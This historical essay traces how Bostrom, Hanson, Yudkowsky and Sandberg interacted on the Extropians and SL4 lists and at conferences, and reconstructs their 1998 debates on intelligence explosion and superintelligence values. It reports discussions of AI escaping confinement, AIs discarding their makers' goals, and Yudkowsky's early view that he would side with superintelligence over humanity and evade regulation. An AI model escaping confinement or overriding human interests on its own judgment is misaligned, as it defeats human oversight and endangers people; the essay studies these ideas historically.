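A small number of people wrote most of the messages. *extropians by date* (1999) indexes a folder of messages from late October to late November 1999. One page lists 100 consecutive messages by 29 authors. Seven authors wrote 66 of them, and sixteen wrote one each. The busiest, who used the name Spudboy100, wrote 15, and Robert Bradbury wrote 13. Yudkowsky wrote two, Sandberg wrote one, and Bostrom and Hanson wrote none.

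Much of that page comes from an argument about religion and the threads that grew out of it, including one about Ayn Rand. Both of Yudkowsky's messages are in a nine-message thread on how to keep an AI from breaking out of confinement. Bradbury, Finney and four others also posted in it. A hundred messages cover only a few days, so Bostrom and Hanson may have written a lot in other weeks. But most of the messages in this sample came from people who do not appear in any history of the field, which suggests that the list was not a regular seminar for future AI risk researchers.

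People could also be prominent on the list without writing much. Five subject lines in the August 2000 index mention Yudkowsky, and several concern his plan to change his name. Another subject line is "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", the slogan of Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a society's goals and that betting markets should be used to choose the policies to reach them. The index does not list authors, so others could have been discussing either man's ideas while he posted nothing.

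How someone used the list can matter more than how often they wrote. In November 1996 members had talked about approaching a person who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, but nobody had done it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to the person himself and remarked that the idea of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the others. More than two years later, he started his own list with the same complaint. The episode suggests that he valued the Extropians as a source of recruits and ideas but was impatient with them from almost his earliest surviving messages.

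### Replies between Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky

A reply is better evidence of contact than a subscription, because the writer must at least have seen the message they are answering. In 1998 Hanson argued with Bostrom about the doomsday argument and with Yudkowsky about the singularity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both worked on the 1999 and 2003 editions of the WTA's FAQ.

Hanson's emailed reply about doomsday is the strongest sign of intellectual engagement here, since he spent a day rereading a book to write it. The September debate is weaker evidence of friendship, because Hanson organised it and invited 34 people.

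The work on the FAQ lasted longer than any of these exchanges. Editing a whole document together requires more cooperation than arguing, and Yudkowsky was doing it several years after he had left to run his own list. This counts against the simplest version of the split view, in which Bostrom's association and Yudkowsky's circle had separated by 1999.

### Who met at the conferences

The Extropy Institute held five conferences in California between 1994 and 2001. The table lists the speakers and panellists who matter most to the history of AI risk.

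| Conference | On the programme |
|---|---|
| Extro 1, Sunnyvale, 1994 | Moravec, More |
| Extro 2, Santa Monica, 1995 | Minsky, More |
| Extro 3, San Jose, 1997 | Drexler, Hanson, Minsky, More, Peterson, Sandberg |
| Extro 4, Berkeley, 1999 | Bostrom, More, Peterson, Sandberg, Vinge |
| Extro 5, San Jose, 2001 | Kurzweil, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky |

Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky each appear once, in different years. Hanson's 1997 panel was about whether AI would arrive gradually or through a singularity. In 1999 Bostrom spoke for the WTA in a session of reports from transhumanist organisations. Yudkowsky's 2001 panel was called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence".

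Sandberg spoke at the same conference as Hanson in 1997, shared a session with Bostrom in 1999 and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky in 2001. By the time he worked with Bostrom at Oxford, he had met people from both of the later circles. If any one person connected the participants in the 1990s, it was more likely Sandberg than Hanson, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who are more famous. However, sharing a panel may have meant only an hour on the same stage.

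A programme does not show who was in the audience. Hanson was working at Berkeley the year before Extro 4 took place there, so he could have heard Bostrom speak without leaving a record. The institute also advertised the parties and meals around its conferences as chances to meet people, and some of the most useful conversations may have happened at those events.

By 2001 organisations were in contact as well as individuals. The Extropy Institute lists the Singularity Institute, then less than a year old, among the sponsors of its Extro 5 conference. The Extropians presented the conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who wanted to restrain technology, though they conceded that artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies had dangers. The event's general message was optimistic, but Yudkowsky, whose institute was the Singularity Institute, spoke there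 about the problem of making superintelligence safe. Three years later, the Extropy Institute held an online summit against a report by President Bush's bioethics council. The keynote speakers included Kurzweil, Minsky and Peterson, but not Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg or Yudkowsky.

The Foresight Institute in Palo Alto was another place where these people could meet. It held gatherings for its Senior Associates, who included Yudkowsky, and Bostrom gave a talk there in 2001. Yudkowsky's title is evidence of a formal tie to Foresight, but not of which gatherings he attended. Foresight's founders, Drexler and Peterson, also spoke at the Extropians' conferences, so some of the same people took part in both groups' meetings.

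The main European meetings were the TransVision conferences. Bostrom publicised them to WTA members, and Sandberg's group was in charge of the second, in Stockholm. The conferences thus connected two men who later worked together at FHI, which gives some support to the idea that the Oxford circle had European roots. But the two also shared a stage in Berkeley two months after the Stockholm conference was due, so their connection did not depend on Europe.

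### Bostrom on the SL4 list

Bostrom still shared his work on the transhumanist lists after he moved to Oxford. In autumn 2004 he told SL4, Yudkowsky's list, that he had finished an essay on human evolution that had been half-written since 2001. The essay was about how evolution that seems to lead "upward" could end badly.

If people could copy and redesign their own minds, those who cared about love, art, humour and friendship would spend time on them, and might lose any competition for resources to minds that wanted only to work. The future could then contain a great deal of intelligence but very little that anyone would value. A possible remedy is what Bostrom called a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to prevent such competition throughout the world.

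Michael Wilson, a member of SL4, replied on 1 October that the essay explained in much greater detail what he had been trying to say. He also hoped to hear Bostrom speak the following weekend at a meeting of ExtroBritannia, a British transhumanist group. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, was less worried. He said that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun"-mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading, and he doubted that keeping other kinds of mind would put a civilisation at much of a disadvantage against aliens. Wilson answered that the danger came from competition within a single civilisation, and that Hagen's cheerfulness about giving up his humanity was what concerned him.

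In the same message, Wilson treated Bostrom's singleton as equivalent to the "Sysop", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that would stop people from harming one another. He thought the need for one might depend on whether "collective volition" worked. This was Yudkowsky's newer proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew and understood more. At least one reader was therefore treating Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas as parts of a single problem. This is evidence that both men influenced a reader, but not that they influenced each other. Wilson also quoted Yudkowsky, but the quotations were about other members' points, not Bostrom's essay.

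Some people wrote to both lists for years. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records Dai posting to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. For a member like Dai, the later forums continued a conversation begun on the Extropians list. Bostrom's 2004 message shows that an Oxford philosopher still thought SL4's members worth consulting a year before FHI opened.

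### What a map of the replies could show

Sandberg (2002), himself a member, plotted a single day of traffic on the Extropians list, 1 August, in *List sociograms*. Each person was a dot whose size depended on how many messages they had sent, and a line joined two people if one had answered the other. Repeated answers made the link stronger and pulled the dots closer together. Sandberg also plotted data from that January and explored it in a virtual reality room in Stockholm, where he could pick up a member's dot and see which others moved with it.

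Sandberg found a small core of people who wrote constantly and mostly answered one another, with regulars around them and occasional writers at the edge. The novelist Damien Broderick nearly always ended up in the centre. Some members Sandberg considered influential, such as Greg Burch, were outside the core, so he concluded that activity on the list was centralised but power was not. His claim about power relied on his own sense of who mattered, because reply counts don't measure influence. His plots come from 2002, when the WTA and the Singularity Institute already existed, so they cannot show how close the founders were before that.

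Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of the whole archive. It would have to compare the number of replies between two people with the number to expect from how active they were. Suppose the archive held 100,000 replies, and that Yudkowsky had written 2 per cent of them and Hanson had received 1 per cent. If people chose whom to answer at random, Yudkowsky would have answered Hanson about

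100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 20 times.

An actual figure of 80 would mean he answered Hanson four times as often as chance predicts. Some of that excess could come from a shared interest in AI, so the analysis should also compare the two men with other people who wrote in the same threads.

The three views predict different results. If the lists were one network from the start, the people who later led AI risk work should have replied to one another much more than expected in the earliest surviving years and kept doing so on SL4. On the meeting-place view, their replies to one another should be close to the expected number after accounting for subject, and each of them should have stronger ties to people who never worked on AI risk. On the split view, the founders should form one cluster at first and separate clusters later, with few replies between the later clusters.

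The counting would be difficult. Wilson's message about Bostrom's essay answered eight people, so a program that links each message to only one earlier message would miss seven of those connections. Members changed addresses and subject lines, and some wrote under several names. Heated quarrels also produce strong links. The core that Sandberg found on 1 August 2002 consisted of people in the middle of such a quarrel. Even a perfect count would start in July 1996, so it could not test whether the list's first members already formed the network that the one-network view describes.

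## What the members argued about superintelligence in September 1998

Finding out whether anyone learned from the replies requires reading one argument closely, because counting replies can't show this. The best-documented argument on the Extropians list is the debate Hanson organised on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Bostrom, Hanson, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all stated their positions at the start, so their later messages show whether any of them changed their minds.

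### How Hanson organised the debate

Vinge had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s, and Hanson thought that conversations about it covered too much ground for anyone to examine the idea critically. He drew up a list of 34 people, himself included, and invited them to comment on Vinge's writings. They included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, and the science fiction authors Gregory Benford and David Brin. Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and I. J. Good were also on the list.

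Thirteen people sent comments: Benford, Bostrom, Brin, Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, scientists whose work the Extropians admired, did not comment. Neither did Good, although Hanson opened his comment with a quotation from Good's 1965 paper.

Hanson (1998) announced the plan to the whole list on 17 August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Each comment could be up to 1,500 words long. Vinge would answer the comments by the start of September, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the list. The discussion ran from 6 to 19 September, though some arguments went on longer. In *Singularity discussion has begun* (Hanson, 1998), he explained that he was both editor and participant and would tell readers which role he was writing in. He asked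 members to agree on what the claims were before arguing about them.

### Bostrom on what people could predict

Bostrom began by separating three things people meant by "the singularity". Verticality is a point at which technology starts to advance extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability means nobody can know what comes afterwards. He thought Vinge believed in all three but had not made clear whether they all belonged to the definition. If progress became vertical and superintelligence appeared, but people had predicted the results correctly, he asked, would that mean there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about what a singularity was?

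Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, and he doubted the claim that nobody could foresee anything beyond it. The claim is very strong because it rules out knowledge of the future that people might otherwise gain by thinking harder. He also pointed out that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

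Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. Above all, people would build the first superintelligence and could therefore influence its values, and its technology would let it rearrange the world to suit those values. So the best guide to the distant future might be what the most influential people would want when they built it. He called this the "track hypothesis". Each plausible value defines a final state of the world, and once events start towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it.

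This argument works only if a superintelligence keeps the values it starts with, and Bostrom thought it would. He saw no reason for a very intelligent being to "revolt" and choose a worthier goal. In his view, such a tendency would at most be a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence's only goal could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

The example anticipates the paperclip-making AI that Bostrom later made famous, but in 1998 he used it to argue that a superintelligence would be predictable. He added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one that wanted park benches. He accepted that a superintelligence might get values its makers had not intended, but said this would take a serious mistake. He did not discuss how easy such a mistake might be to make.

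Bostrom later developed the observation into the "orthogonality thesis", which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Hanson had made a similar point on the list in July 1998, when he asked another member why he linked intelligence so closely to motivation, since greater intelligence seemed to change people's tactics much more than their primary purposes. Bostrom or Hanson could have taken the idea from the other, or they could have reached it independently.

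### Why Hanson and More expected no explosion

Hanson agreed with Vinge on many points. He expected a much wider variety of minds within a century, including uploads that ran faster than biological brains, but he disputed the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones at an ever-increasing rate.

Hanson considered an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer finishes each round sooner than the last, and its intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. He thought the task would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Teachers, for example, start with the most valuable concepts, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at about the same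 pace because they had become harder to design.

Hanson's other argument was that faster or cleverer workers make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but not the growth rate. An economy growing by 4 per cent a year might jump from 100 to 150, but the next year it would grow by 4 per cent again, to 156. An explosion needs something that keeps raising the growth rate. He allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but that would have been happening for thousands of years already, so it was no reason to expect a sudden break.

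Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which cannot understand people. He replied that goldfish seem unable to understand anything abstract, whereas people can reason about many kinds of mind, and groups of people understand things that none of their members do. Finney argued instead that a butterfly understands nothing but still avoids large animals, so people might at least predict a few simple things about a superintelligence.

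Sullivan went further and argued that any healthy human could understand whatever a superintelligence understood, given enough time. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, a long sequel to his comment, called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) states could carry out. Someone with enough paper and time could work through it one step at a time, but a brain, with only about 10^14 connections, could never hold all of it at once. This is a good reply to Sullivan but a weaker one to Hanson, who had claimed only that people could understand the general nature of other minds.

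More, though optimistic about technology, was among the sceptics. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that it would quickly become much more than human, because humans already had human-level intelligence and had not yet made themselves fundamentally smarter. In his view, a machine that thought faster would not help much without better ideas about what intelligence is.

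Max More also thought the rest of the world would slow a superintelligence down, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see much improvement in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", but promised to treat all computers with respect in case he was wrong.

He made one exception: physical change might be fast if advanced nanotechnology came first. Bostrom built an argument on almost exactly that case. In *Singularity* (Bostrom, 1998), a message of 8 September, he tried to show that very rapid change did not depend on anyone learning how to program a superintelligence:

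1. People develop machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule.
2. They use these machines to upload human minds, and to build computers a million times as powerful as a brain.
3. The best human minds run on these computers. In one day each experiences a million days, or about 2,700 years.
4. The uploads control a molecular laboratory that works as fast as they think, so they do not have to wait for people to test their designs.
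5. They design better computers, gather raw materials and build larger machines to run on.

All of this could happen within 24 hours. The argument addresses More's point about slow experiments, but the 24-hour estimate depends on the assumption, made in the first two steps, that people can build the assemblers and copy a brain.

### Yudkowsky's forecast

Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences improved the species that built them or took its members apart for their atoms. If the interests of humanity and the superintelligences conflicted, he would side with the superintelligences.

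His reason was that he did not know what was ultimately good. He thought a superintelligence would be better able to work it out, more likely to be motivated by it and better able to achieve it. If it exterminated people, it would do so for reasons they would accept if they were intelligent enough. He admitted that this depended on moral questions having true answers, and that if they did not, he could be "suicidally wrong". His T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them, which he described as a target date rather than a prediction.

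On 18 September he told the list that, given computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he believed he could have an AI with more than human scientific ability running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power he would probably need ten years, but even a substantial fraction of the existing internet might be enough. He wrote that he believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about.

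Yudkowsky's forecast assumed a Manhattan Project, which he never got, so it went untested. His confidence in it rested on a design that he had not finished writing down, while Hanson was reasoning from the history of economies.

### Doublings that add up to four years

That same day Hanson examined a passage from an older essay of Yudkowsky's, *Staring into the Singularity*. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The passage supposes that computers become as capable as the people who design computers, and take over the work. They need two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is

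2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, so the computers' speed becomes infinite at the end. Most of the increase comes very late. After three and a half years the computers are 8 times as fast as at the start, and they become 1,024 times as fast only about a day and a half before the end.

This result holds only if every doubling needs the same amount of thought. Hanson's objection suggests that each doubling is harder than the last. If each is twice as hard, the computers need two years of thought for the first doubling, four for the second and eight for the third. But they do the second at twice their original speed and the third at four times their original speed, so each doubling takes two calendar years.

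| Doubling | Years, if all are equally hard | Years, if each is twice as hard as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1/2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 2 |
| First ten together | Just under 4 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, growth is only exponential. The computers are 4 times as fast as at the start after four years and 1,024 times as fast after twenty, but they never reach infinite speed.

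Hanson would therefore have to show more than that improvements get harder. If each doubling of speed is one and a half times as hard as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which adds up to 8 years, so the explosion is only delayed. To prevent it, difficulty has to at least double whenever speed doubles.

Hanson had some evidence that extra effort had brought much less than a proportional return. The world's population had tripled since 1930, yet computers had not begun to double in speed three times as often. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. But he did not know how many people had worked on computer hardware over the years, and asked whether anyone on the list had the figures.

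Yudkowsky answered within hours that he had written the passage to introduce positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that nobody could assume that the doubling time would stay the same or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He also thought the passage understated his case, because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought rather than its speed. He kept his conclusion without the calculation, so it now had to rest on his account of how an AI would improve itself.

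### The argument over self-improving AI

Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". It could start out much less capable than a person if it could rewrite its own code. Its progress would depend on its computing power, the efficiency of its code and its intelligence. Greater intelligence would let it write more efficient code, which would make it more intelligent again.

Whether this process runs away depends on how large each gain in intelligence is compared with the one before. If every gain leads to another half as large, an initial gain of 1 adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the AI's progress levels off, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If every gain leads to another at least as large, the AI keeps improving until something else stops it.

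In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and he tried to strengthen it. He wrote that nearly all people have similar levels of intelligence, and that this might be because of a universal bottleneck at that level. He then argued that humans are a poor guide to AI, because people cannot rewire their own brains. He added that an AI with human abilities would also have the speed and accuracy of a machine, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could consult the chess computer Deep Blue inside his own head. Yudkowsky conceded several times that More could be right. He thought an AI might stay at the human level for years, though for no more than ten.

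On 8 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky where his conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. Hanson said that people had become much more capable over 100,000 years, mainly through many small improvements, and that whole societies had improved together. He asked why one isolated program should find a long series of easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied an hour later that he had designed the AI and was describing how he thought it would work. Evolution had improved human beings from outside, while a seed AI would improve itself, and he thought nothing in nature was similar enough to learn from. But he also appealed to the history of AI, which he described as a few big successes in a wasteland of failures.

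In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a message of 10 September, Hanson pointed out that this was also an argument by analogy. He argued that if half a dozen insights explained most progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. He also cited Douglas Lenat, the AI researcher whose program EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, but Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big ideas. He had moved on to CYC, a project to collect a vast number of small pieces of knowledge.

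That evening Yudkowsky wrote down five big insights in about a sentence each, and said Lenat was wrong because CYC had failed in all its major goals. He added that a short statement can take years to understand, and gave Einstein's general relativity as an example. One of the five insights was neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. McCluskey told Yudkowsky that researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove they had helped.

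Neural networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems, so Yudkowsky was right to include them. But this does not settle his argument with Hanson, because making them work took decades of faster computers and many smaller discoveries. Hanson was still defending CYC when the two debated again in 2008.

The most productive exchange came after the official end of the discussion. Hanson described an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it can try each idea faster. But it tries the most promising and easiest ideas first, so the remaining ones are less likely to work and take more effort to try. On 27 September Yudkowsky thanked Hanson for exactly the kind of argument he had wanted to hear.

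Yudkowsky agreed that an AI at a given level of intelligence would find improvements easy at first and hard later. He compared the levels to the rungs of a ladder, where each rung makes the climber's arms a little longer. An AI that can always reach the next rung climbs to the top, but one that still cannot reach it after a few tries stays where it is until a programmer helps.

Hanson then wrote equations for how fast an AI could increase its power, efficiency and intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted them with one minor reservation in *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a reply forwarded to the list on 1 October. He added that any reasonable relation between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement produces a curve that is either flat or sharp.

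Yudkowsky's statement is mathematically false. If an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its ability, its ability grows exponentially, without stopping or exploding. If the rate rises more slowly than ability, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the earlier example, this happens if every doubling is three times as hard as the one before, and the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years. His statement leaves out the steady growth that Hanson considered most likely. He could have replied that steady growth would be an unlikely coincidence for one program, but he would then have needed to explain why economies grow steadily.

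### Vinge's answer and Hanson's complaint

Vinge's replies were more cautious than many of the messages about him. He considered very rapid progress a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not part of his definition. He argued that natural selection tests new designs by letting creatures live or die, whereas people can imagine the results first, which is far quicker. Progress could speed up again if machines ran such simulations faster than a brain does.

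He had no decisive argument against Hanson on whether people could understand superhuman minds. He still felt intuitively that they could not, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more "level-headed" view plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have much better intuitions to draw on. He dated this change to the years before the debate, so Hanson's comment cannot have caused all of it.

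Vinge also described a future in which the singularity never happens. In it, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power makes software more effective by the same amount. Large projects keep failing, and in 2050 experts say this was obvious all along.

Vinge hoped that any transition would be slow, because that would be much safer. He worried most about a sudden transition during an arms race, in which two countries each believe that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the last hours both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. None of the other positions described here made competition between states so central to the danger.

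Yudkowsky's comment moved Vinge, who took his reaction as a reason for caution. He noted that many successful ideologies had included the claim that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

Hanson was not satisfied, and on 7 September he told the list that the main issue was now timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might build superhuman minds within a billion years and become very hard to imagine. Vinge expected such minds within a few decades and that transformation a few years later, and Hanson saw no analysis that supported those dates. Finney suggested that the total power of computers would soon exceed that of human brains. Hanson replied that even then, at the current pace, their total power would double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

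On 16 September Vinge repeated his two basic claims. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast transition through networks of small computers, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up on the discussion. He wrote that he had assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and would not defend his opinions on speed.

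Hanson was also frustrated with the other participants, who kept defending their own versions of the singularity. He told Yudkowsky on 11 September that he had asked about Vinge's version to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would happen to the Earth, and that did not depend on what Vinge had in mind. He was right that a forecast can be true whatever its author meant. But Hanson needed one fixed claim to test, and in two weeks the members never agreed on one.

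As a result, Hanson, the economist best placed to criticise Bostrom's argument about uploads, did not address it. He thought Vinge had explicitly disowned that route to the singularity, but five days later Vinge said he did not think he had.

### Whether to choose a superintelligence's values

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, a question Hanson had not asked. Bostrom had argued that it would. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky argued that it would discard them, because arbitrary goals would sooner or later fail to survive its questioning, while goals it had reasoned its way to would get stronger. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this became certain beyond some point. He allowed that programmed goals might survive, but considered this very improbable and warned that nobody should try it.

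Bostrom and Yudkowsky directly discussed that essay's contents only once in September. Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a "singleton", or single supreme authority, could still allow competition within itself, and repeated his thesis that a permanent one would form before long.

They returned to values in December. Bostrom told Yudkowsky that delaying the singularity for a year would be the right thing to do if it greatly improved everyone's chances of surviving it. He also doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. He argued that it might know what was right and not care, so its makers should give it strong moral motives and a moral system that valued human survival.

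In his reply of 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the makers might get the values wrong, or that two of the values might conflict. An AI ordered to protect humans, but with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He thought there was about a 1 per cent chance that imposed values would save people who would otherwise die. He thought programmers should instead build an AI that looked for the correct answers to moral questions.

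In a message the next day, Bostrom (1998) admitted that a mistake might well be fatal but thought that safeguards could make one less likely. For example, the AI's moral system could let people overrule its other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to an enormous truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed to climb aboard early and get into the driver's seat. He hoped to write a paper over Christmas on how to control a superintelligence. He suggested that they agree to disagree on whether it was moral to put human survival first.

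Bostrom's position in December was closer to later work on AI safety than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky saw more clearly how an AI might follow a badly worded goal to a terrible result, and he concluded that people should not choose its goals at all. In February 1999, Yudkowsky praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that did not think like people, but still held that an AI needed no initial goals. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action.

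### Who changed their mind

None of the five dropped his main position during the debate. Hanson still expected steady growth, More expected a surge, and Yudkowsky expected an explosion. Bostrom still thought people could choose a superintelligence's values. On 18 September, Yudkowsky made fun of the result in a parody of the King James Bible. In the parody, the singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" (himself), and each describes it in terms of his own profession. Each trusts his own field above all others, and "they are still debating" at the end.

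The argument most clearly influenced what Yudkowsky chose to work on. In *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message of 7 September, he announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a half-finished document of about 210,000 characters on how to design a seed AI. He credited More with prompting it by denying that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had started to list everything that would affect the answer, then realised that the list needed its own page. He was not persuaded, but he would not have written the document when he did without More's objection.

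Hanson's questions also led Yudkowsky to replace a loose illustration with equations and to state where he thought an AI would get stuck. Hanson read all of Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI", which left Yudkowsky impressed and honoured. Hanson had meant to stop answering him, but their disagreement was serious enough that they were still arguing at the end of the month. This suggests the list was more than a place where they happened to meet.

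These messages already contain several later disputes about AI, including how quickly an AI could improve itself and whether its makers could control its values. Sandberg raised another in his comment, whether one group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else. He thought this unlikely because nuclear weapons had not given the United States control of the world, and the developers of a superintelligence would also have competitors. He added that a small group would lack the specialists to get far ahead in every field at once. Bostrom, who later became his colleague, instead predicted a single dominant power in his singleton thesis, though not necessarily one that began as a small group.

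The members had no common plan either. On 8 September a member who signed himself den Otter suggested that transhumanists had a huge advantage in any race to superintelligence, because so many of them had scientific and technical talent. Yudkowsky replied that they had no money or power. He wrote that any advantage belonged to particular people and laboratories, and that the Extropians would only slow things down if they all worked together.

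## How Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to see AI as a danger, 1996–2004

In December 1998 Bostrom wanted to build moral values into a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky told him this was exactly the wrong answer. Three years later their views were much closer. Yudkowsky had written a long design for an AI that would be good to people, and Bostrom had put badly programmed superintelligence fourth on a list of ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out. One may have persuaded the other, or each may have had his own reasons.

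| Year | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Writes *Staring into the Singularity*, on how fast machines might improve | Writes his first paper on the doomsday argument |
| 1998 | Expects a superintelligence to discard any values people give it | Argues that its makers can choose its values, and writes a paper on when it might arrive |
| 1999–2000 | Plans to build an AI before nanotechnology destroys humanity, and co-founds the Singularity Institute | Argues on the Extropians list that a superintelligence could keep its original values |
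| 2001 | Publishes a design for a benevolent AI | Presents a paper on existential risks and posts it to the list |
| 2002 | Tests whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement | Publishes the paper in a journal |
| 2003 | Mentions an AI that makes paperclips | Publishes a paperclip example of his own, and *Astronomical Waste* |
| 2004 | Describes his old belief that superintelligence would be benevolent as a mistake | Tells the SL4 list about his essay on how evolution could end badly |

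### Why Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence soon

Yudkowsky's earliest messages are enthusiastic. In a November 1996 letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, he called the technology's use in raising intelligence "far more powerful" than its promise of material abundance.

His reasons for hurrying, as he later looked back on them, ran roughly as follows:

1. If anything is truly valuable, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is.
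2. If nothing is truly valuable, a world in which an AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one.
3. So he should try to build a superintelligence in either case.

Both premises have gaps. An AI could discover what is valuable and not care, as Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998. And even if no moral truth exists independently of what people want, people still want to live, which gives them a reason to prefer a future in which they survive.

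In February 1999 Yudkowsky tried to argue without the moral premises. He told Bostrom that an AI needed no initial goals even if morality was subjective, and that superintelligences probably had no goal systems at all, because goals were peculiar to human minds.

That March he applied this view to the question of who would survive. A list member, den Otter, had proposed a spacecraft, and perhaps a colony on Mars, as a refuge from the singularity. Yudkowsky replied that there was effectively no chance that some people would survive, transformed, while others died. "We're all in this together," he wrote. In another message that day, he said he would do nothing irrevocable until he had enough superintelligence to reach the same truth from any starting point. But he acknowledged that very advanced minds might be sensitive to how they began, a possibility that mattered to everyone else.

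In August someone asked the list what "surviving the singularity" meant, and another member described a sea of turmoil. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote, meaning to reassure, that given a worldwide computer network, some code for a self-improving AI and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

When Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and 2000, he was worried about extinction, but not from AI. He called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he saw AI as the way to prevent this. He set 2010 as the target date, with 2005 preferable, because he thought that was probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted his supporters to oppose or evade the rules, and to move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

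Yudkowsky's plan defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, "thus permanently preventing the Singularity". A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". This resembles Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which also measures a disaster by the permanent loss of what intelligent life could have become. Bostrom had already drafted the sentence in the 1998 Transhumanist Declaration that described the extinction of intelligent life as a tragedy. The two men therefore judged disasters by a shared standard while they still disagreed about whether AI could cause one.

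### The argument about goals in early 1999

Bostrom did not think early AIs would be very dangerous. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 28 February 1999, he wrote that ordinary precautions should be enough for machines of roughly human ability. People could confine them, or a group could watch them closely. He expected danger only from "seriously superhuman malicious intellects".

Yudkowsky answered that Bostrom's approach would work only if the goals lasted into the superhuman stage. He still thought they would not last, and that the AIs would therefore keep changing and their makers would keep shutting them down.

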